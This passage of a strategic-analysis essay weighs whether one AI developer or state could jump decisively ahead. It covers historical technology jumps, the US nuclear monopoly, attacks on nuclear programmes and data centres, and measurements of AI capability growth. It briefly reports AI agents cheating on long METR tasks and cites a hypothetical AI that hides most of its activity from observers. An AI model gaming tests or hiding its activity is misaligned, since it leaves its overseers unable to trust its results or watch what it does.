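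The power of an explosive can be measured by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, from early gunpowder to the best chemical explosives of the 1940s, this figure rose from about 0.5 to about 2, doubling about every 500 years. For the Nagasaki bomb, the figure was about 4,500, roughly eleven more doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates about 7,000 years, and other ways of extending the trend still give more than 3,000.

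The same bomb was unremarkable in cost. In 2014 dollars, making one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises their figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the rest of a conventional bomb. The post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 weapons, atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing. The large drop in the cost of destruction therefore took several more years of production after the one-day jump in explosive power.

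Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps. The sizes below come from the main investigation.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
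| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
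| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

A record on one measure can bring its owner very little power. Only three of the ten were weapons, and one of those, the Paris Gun, was of little military use. It fired shells 25 miles into the air, but they were small and it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month, and a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

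Some of the jumps were also foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they could, the record jumped to reflect sixteen years of improvement. Grace thinks anyone following the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the intercontinental missile in the same way. A rival that tracks the underlying abilities may have years of warning even if the final step is abrupt.

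### How common jumps are in general

Grace reports that 32 per cent of the trends (38 by most counts, though 37 in Grace's introduction) had at least one large, robust jump. This percentage is probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions, many from people who had answered a request for discontinuous technologies and some from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It acknowledges that its cases are probably heavily skewed towards large jumps, and the main page calls the results a "loose upper bound". Even among these trends, large, robust jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of each trend's history.

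Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Sempere called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24 per cent of the sample, and guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8 per cent, which Sempere rounded to 10 per cent.

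Excluding printing, the big jumps came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it began earlier. Sempere therefore estimated a yearly chance of about 1 per cent for a technology that jumps at some point, and 0.1 per cent for technologies in general. For AI, Sempere instinctively raised the chance of a jump at some point to 30 per cent, and the yearly chance, assuming one happens, to 2 per cent. Together these imply about a 5 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any decade.

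Sempere's sample is better suited to estimating a base rate, but one person made all the judgements. An AI Impacts researcher found eight technologies that both projects had examined. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three. That is close to the one in three that Sempere had guessed would survive. The Wikipedia list is also biased, since people are more likely to write about inventions that changed the world. Sempere also warned that the estimates might apply only while humans do the research, which would no longer be the case in an intelligence explosion.

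A change in the rate of progress may matter more to rivals than a jump. Northland could have gained its ten years on Southland through smooth progress. Grace found a relatively sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year from 1987. Grace made this observation quickly and says it needs checking. If the pattern holds, a country that sees its rival make a sudden advance should expect more of them.

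Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the observer. One reader of Sempere's estimate asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. The Aztecs encountered large ships suddenly, after European shipbuilders had improved them step by step.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It did not use that monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

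For most of those four years it had very few bombs. The table compares the official figures in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) with Gartner's higher figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Official stockpile | Gartner's series |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

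The government kept these numbers secret for decades. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the early ones in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Even the generals planning a nuclear war often didn't know them. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), an essay in a student journal, describes a 1947 plan called Broiler, for which planners counted on having at least 100 bombs. The stockpile held barely 50 in June 1948.

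Delivering the bombs would have been just as hard. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command had 22 bombers that could carry one, and missions to some of the targets would have been one-way. Crews had outdated maps and photographs, and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949. In 1948 the Soviet Union and its allies had about 250 divisions, facing fewer than 20 Western ones.

In May 1949, a military committee estimated what would happen if the United States dropped atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) summarises the committee's report, known as the Harmon Report. The attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but it might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. Even with that much damage, the United States could not be sure of a quick victory.

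### Why nobody adopted preventive war

Several people nevertheless proposed attacking first. Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* shows that the philosopher publicly supported a form of preventive war in the early post-war years. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this, and marked the relevant paragraphs when they sent the report to the White House.

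Some of the boldest proposals came after the US nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950, the navy secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview and lost his post. The timing fits the idea that a leading state is most tempted to attack while its advantage is shrinking, although the Korean War, which had begun that summer, may also explain the proposals.

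The government set out its reasons for rejecting preventive war in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper of April 1950. *NSC 68* argued that an atomic attack alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that they could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, allies would doubt that the war was just, and a stable international order would be difficult to build afterwards. The paper did accept pre-emption, meaning striking first when a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin.

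Truman wrote in a memoir that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, describes moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason why the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. The military difficulties would also have been enough to explain the decision, so we can't tell from these four years what the American government would have done if victory had been easy.

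The following years are a slightly better test, because by 1952 the official US stockpile had reached 841 weapons, far more than the Soviet Union had. The United States still did not attack, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own atomic bombs, at least against America's allies. The United States did not have a large arsenal until after it had lost its monopoly.

### How quickly rivals caught up

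Bostrom drew on a table of strategically important technology races to estimate how far behind the nearest competitor would be. These were the gaps between the two superpowers for the technologies in that table, measured from the first test or flight except in the last row.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
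| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, deployed 1970 | Soviet Union, deployed 1975 | about 5 years |

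Some of these gaps depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet fusion device of 1953 was much weaker than the American one, and the Soviet Union first tested a modern two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth in February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

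The lead also changed hands, so neither country could assume that a lead in one technology would carry over to the next. But these lags were between two very large states that were both spending heavily on the same goals. Other countries can be much further behind even when the top two are close. Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after the United States, France fifteen years after and China nineteen.

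### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Countries have sometimes bombed a rival's nuclear programme to stop it. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled a dataset of every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. The dataset is much more useful than a list of famous air raids because it also includes some occasions when a government considered an attack but held back. It can't include plans that remain secret.

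Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack when they think the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. Contrary to earlier arguments, fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. But Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several governments that held back for those reasons. In the 1980s, India's leaders planned to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called off one raid at the last minute, partly because they feared condemnation. The two findings could both hold if such fears don't stop governments from planning an attack but sometimes stop them from carrying it out.

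The number of attacks on nuclear programmes depends on the definition. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941, most of them during wars already under way. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), counts only three that singled out nuclear facilities, in Norway, Iraq and Syria. Good Authority, a political science website, found only two peacetime attacks before the strikes of 2025: the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria, both of which followed several wars.

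Every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear facilities came under attack was a non-democracy. Attacks on nuclear-armed states are rarer. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities but did not do so. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant during the 1991 Gulf War but missed.

### The strike on China that never came

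Of these cases, the American debate over China most closely resembles a leading power watching a major rival approach a decisive technology. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. Fuhrmann reports that the options discussed included attacking Chinese nuclear plants with tactical nuclear weapons and having Taiwanese saboteurs infiltrate the mainland to destroy them.

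The United States did neither, partly because officials thought the military risks too high, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The United States had an enormous nuclear advantage, and until then China had no nuclear weapons. If attacking China still seemed too dangerous, attacking the AI industry of a country that can retaliate with nuclear missiles should seem more so. However, Kennedy's government was trying to stop China from becoming the fifth nuclear power, not from dominating the world. A government that thought a rival's AI was about to let it dominate the world might accept a much greater risk.

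### How much delay the attacks achieved

| Attack | Immediate result | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1942–44 | Allied raids and sabotage damaged a heavy water plant; saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its stock | The bombing of November 1943 set production back by a few months |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a research reactor | Iraq began a more determined effort to build a bomb |
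| Iraq, 1991 | American bombing heavily damaged some plants | Other plants survived, partly because the United States didn't know about them |
| Zaafaraniyah, Iraq, 1993 | American cruise missiles hit an enrichment plant | Significantly reduced one method of enriching uranium |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed an unfinished reactor | Syria bulldozed the site |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and American strikes hit the main enrichment sites | Official American estimates ranged from a few months to two years |

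In 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007, peacetime raids modestly delayed the programmes they hit. Wartime raids achieved less, because many bombs missed and the attackers often didn't know where the important sites were. The most effective attacks came long before the target was close to having a nuclear weapon, when they were also hardest to justify under international law.

Osirak is the most disputed case. Israel destroyed the reactor, and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs. According to Braut-Hegghammer, recent evidence indicates that Iraq intended to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons. After the attack, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons with much more focus and was close to being able to build them when the 1991 war interrupted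 it. The raid may therefore have delayed one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to find another.

Braut-Hegghammer expects the effect of an attack to depend on how advanced the programme is. A country that has only begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that already has all the necessary knowledge can rebuild faster and now has a stronger reason to want a deterrent. Attacks can also lead a country to continue the work in secret, which gives outsiders a false sense of security.

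Iran was at the advanced end of this range. In June 2025 Israel bombed its nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched close to weapons grade, which makes any single estimate of the delay hard to trust.

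The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months later, on 28 February 2026. Estimates of what the second campaign added have the same weakness, because bombs destroy buildings and machines more reliably than they destroy knowledge or hidden material. Governments have also targeted the scientists who hold that knowledge. Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists* describes a dataset in which at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national programmes.

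### Data centres as targets

The 2026 war also included confirmed attacks on data centres. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Iran launched swarms of drones at American-owned facilities in the Gulf the day after the opening American and Israeli strikes. The drones damaged sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

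More than six months later, these sites were still mostly offline. In September, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that customers had to move their work to other regions and that some lost data permanently.

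The strikes were retaliation in a war that had already begun, and they hit ordinary cloud facilities, not a rival's project to build superintelligence. But they show that drones can disable large, well-funded facilities for longer than the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate for MAIM. Iran was also willing to attack property owned by companies from a nuclear-armed country, although it was already at war with that country and the buildings were in other countries.

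The attacks also affected plans for AI. The Emirates had persuaded Washington to sell it advanced AI chips and had announced a five-gigawatt data centre complex with OpenAI as its first tenant. By September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates was considering underground data centres. If it builds them and other countries copy the idea, future saboteurs will face much harder targets, as happened with nuclear programmes after Osirak.

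### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Iraq and Syria each had one main nuclear facility, so a single raid could set back either country's programme. Fuhrmann lists six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy. The leading AI companies are more like Iran because their computing power is spread across many places and they can copy their models over a network. The closest equivalent to a single reactor is an advanced chip factory, but destroying one could delay all its customers, possibly including the attacker.

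It is probably also too late for an early strike. AI developers in the United States and China already know how to build very capable systems, and much of that knowledge is public. On Braut-Hegghammer's account, an attack at this stage is most likely to make the target speed up its programme. Nuclear programmes also had few civilian users, whereas a large data centre may run hospital records and payroll for customers in dozens of countries, including the attacker's allies. An attack would therefore do the attacker more political damage. Civilian use also makes AI look ordinary and so less threatening. If Fuhrmann and Kreps are right that perceived threat drives attacks, this may be one reason no government has yet bombed a rival's laboratory.

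Even a short delay could be more valuable against an AI programme than it was against a nuclear one. Losing six months made little difference to a country that needed ten years to build a bomb, but during an intelligence explosion the same delay could set the leader back by years' worth of progress. A government that had dismissed air strikes because they would gain only a little time might then find them worth the risk.

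The American nuclear monopoly is a poor guide to how soon an AI leader could use its advantage. The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 because it could produce uranium and plutonium only slowly. A company that has finished training a model can run thousands of copies almost immediately, and could use them for cyberattacks without building anything new. New sensors or missile defences would still need factories, so the comparison with the 1940s remains useful for those.

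Relying on the restraint the United States showed then would also be a mistake. *NSC 68* objected that an attack would start a long war, kill enormous numbers of people and leave a world that nobody could govern. A leader that thought it could disable its rival's weapons within hours, with few deaths, would find most of those objections much less persuasive.

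## Measurements: how quickly AI capabilities have changed

Researchers have tracked AI capabilities for several years, and their measurements provide some evidence about whether one actor's AI can jump ahead. They have found steady trends, faster trends and a few apparent jumps. A government can plan around a steady trend, but a faster one leaves it less time to prepare, and a jump may leave it none.

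### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long each successful attempt takes. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

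A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

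Horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit as of October 2026, a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158). At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold each year.

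Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through most of this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which probably exaggerated their progress in those years. The easy stretch can't explain why horizons have kept growing so fast since then.

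METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested possibility is that METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

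A jump would show up as a model far above the trend line. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. At 129 days per doubling, that increase would have taken nearly five and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of the trend. This is much smaller than the jumps AI Impacts collected. The three-month figure is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from two months behind the trend to thirteen months ahead of it.

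The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating is also a problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

METR's newest work, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out on 20 November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the result as continued exponential growth in some abilities, after a period in which time horizons doubled every four months. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered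 none of the designs useful.

### The Capabilities Index

Time horizons depend on one organisation's set of mostly technical tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests by different people into one score. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

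The slope measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. If the slope is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, one that is 10 points better scores 73 per cent, and one that is 30 points better scores 95 per cent. We can compare two models that never took the same test through other models that took both tests.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. That training works best where a computer can check the answer, so Epoch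 AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, most of Anthropic's tests are private and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company this autumn and used the index to estimate how quickly its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

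When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than others do. A change in who leads can also make a combined trend speed up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Most of that acceleration happened because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year, overtook OpenAI, whose revenue had been growing three- to fourfold.

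### Two tests that models went from failing to passing

Some results have changed much faster than either trend. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize verified the perfect score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

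One model's score rose 30 percentage points when only the software around it changed. Such changes take much less time than training a model, so a capability can improve quickly even between model generations.

The UK AI Security Institute runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an AI tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Nobody had planted a way in, and the two Astra models did original security research to find one. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

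The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attackers more initial access than intended. The success rate would probably be lower without those advantages, but they don't explain why one OpenAI model always failed and its successors always succeeded.

For neither result can the size of the jump be measured in years of earlier progress. If every earlier model failed a test, there is no trend to compare the result with, and the scores don't show how close those models came to passing.

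### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Breaking into a network takes many steps, and the attack fails if any of them does. Suppose a model halves its error rate on each step with every new generation, and errors are independent. Its chance of completing the whole attack changes like this:

| Chance of failing a step | Success on one step | Success on 30 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
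| 20% | 80% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 4% | 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 47% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 98.8% | 69% | 28% |
| 0.6% | 99.4% | 83% | 53% |

The same steady improvement looks like shrinking gains to someone who tests only single steps, and like three generations of no progress followed by a rapid rise to someone who tests only the 100-step attack. This also answers Yudkowsky's example of an AI that can hide 95 per cent of its activity, since its progress may be smooth and measurable as long as someone measures the parts of that ability.

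Tests also have a floor and a ceiling, so scores alone can make AI seem to leap forward and then stall. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gets 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4, GPT-4o 88.7 and GPT-4.1 90.2. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so hardly any room for improvement was left.

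Researchers were debating whether AI abilities appear suddenly before the question had much to do with rivalry between states. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well. They called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring methods had created most of these jumps. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right scores zero if only exact answers count. When they gave partial credit, many of the sharp rises became gradual. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

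Later work partly supported each side. Ruan and colleagues (2024) predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from the scores of weaker models. Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's prediction error falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit.

A rival is often right to use an all-or-nothing score, because an attack that stops at the second-to-last step does little damage. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is still encouraging, because it means a government could foresee many dangerous abilities by tracking partial success.

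Tracking AI capabilities would require more than tracking model size. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scored only 137.

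The opposite can happen too. METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in general capability. So neither measure reliably substitutes for the other.

### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and many people thought it broke the trend. METR's time horizon measurements can't show whether it did, because they become unreliable at 16 hours. Even if horizons had only kept doubling every 129 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would have reached about 17 hours two months later.

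Anthropic's index is more useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well.

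A larger training run could explain a one-off step. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released this year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. In a discussion below *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Mythos to have used more. The loss figures also fit a step, since Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 and Claude Fable 5.1 still had 0.248 in August. But Anthropic's index rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 174.6 for Fable 5.1, so capability improved even though the loss barely changed. By November the loss of Anthropic's best unreleased model had fallen to 0.225.

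Mythos was most likely a modest step on top of a trend that had already sped up. It was still enough to cross an important threshold in hacking, which shows how much a step that size can matter. But other models, including a competitor's, kept improving after it, and within eight months two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network.

### Algorithms and computing power

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The size of a single training run is now a poor guide to what a model can do.

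Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs a sixth of the computing power to train an equally capable model after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. A model that first took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3 × 10^24 two years later. Efficiency doubles about every four and a half months, compared with the three-month doubling time that Davidson and Houlden assume for all software improvements together.

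The sixfold figure may not apply to everyone, because some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by only 10 per cent in a small run but fourfold in one with 100,000 times as much computing power. A follower that stole such a method would gain little until it had enough chips to use it. A leader whose supply of chips stopped growing would also find fewer of these gains, which makes a software explosion somewhat less likely. Davidson expects the effect to be small if companies measure their algorithms every few months at the scale they currently use.

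Smaller training runs make a rival's progress harder to see. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of capacity, could carry out 10^26 operations in about a month. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s, twenty times as many, in the third quarter of 2026. The small share of chips needed for such a run weakens Katzke and Futerman's hope of spotting a superintelligence project by the size of its data centres. The laboratory as a whole would still stand out, because research takes far more computing power than one run, but satellite images wouldn't show which of its many computing jobs was the important one.

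Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### How much AI already contributes to AI research

AI clearly helps its developers, but researchers have had trouble measuring how much. Controlled experiments now tend to leave out the people who benefit most. In an update to its study of software developers, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the speed-up measured on the remaining tasks was probably too low.

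Surveys tend to overstate the gains from AI. In METR's (2026) survey, respondents said that AI made their work worth twice as much in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew from earlier research that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

A third approach starts from output. Anthropic said that its code output had risen eightfold. In a July analysis, METR (2026) used this formula, where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI:

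increase in research productivity = M^β

If β is one half, an eightfold increase in code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, they become between 2.3 and 2.7 times as productive. Thomas Kwa, who made the estimate, describes it as his personal opinion, which others at METR don't share. One reader objected that AI lets a team test many more ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before. If so, eight times as much code may mean much less than eight times as much research.

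Researchers who become more productive also have to share the same chips, so in Davidson and Houlden's central case, 2.8 times the labour gives only about 1.7 times the research input.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better access. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. With the estimate of 1.9, this implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This result agrees with the calculation from code output partly by luck, because both numbers could easily have been different. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

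This twofold speed-up is the best available evidence that the feedback Good described has begun, but it is far below the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden estimate for fully automated research. It also can't show whether r is above 1, because the speed-up could grow as AI improves or level off when researchers reach the tasks that AI does badly. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though METR changed its mind about this several times during the study.

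### What outsiders can't see

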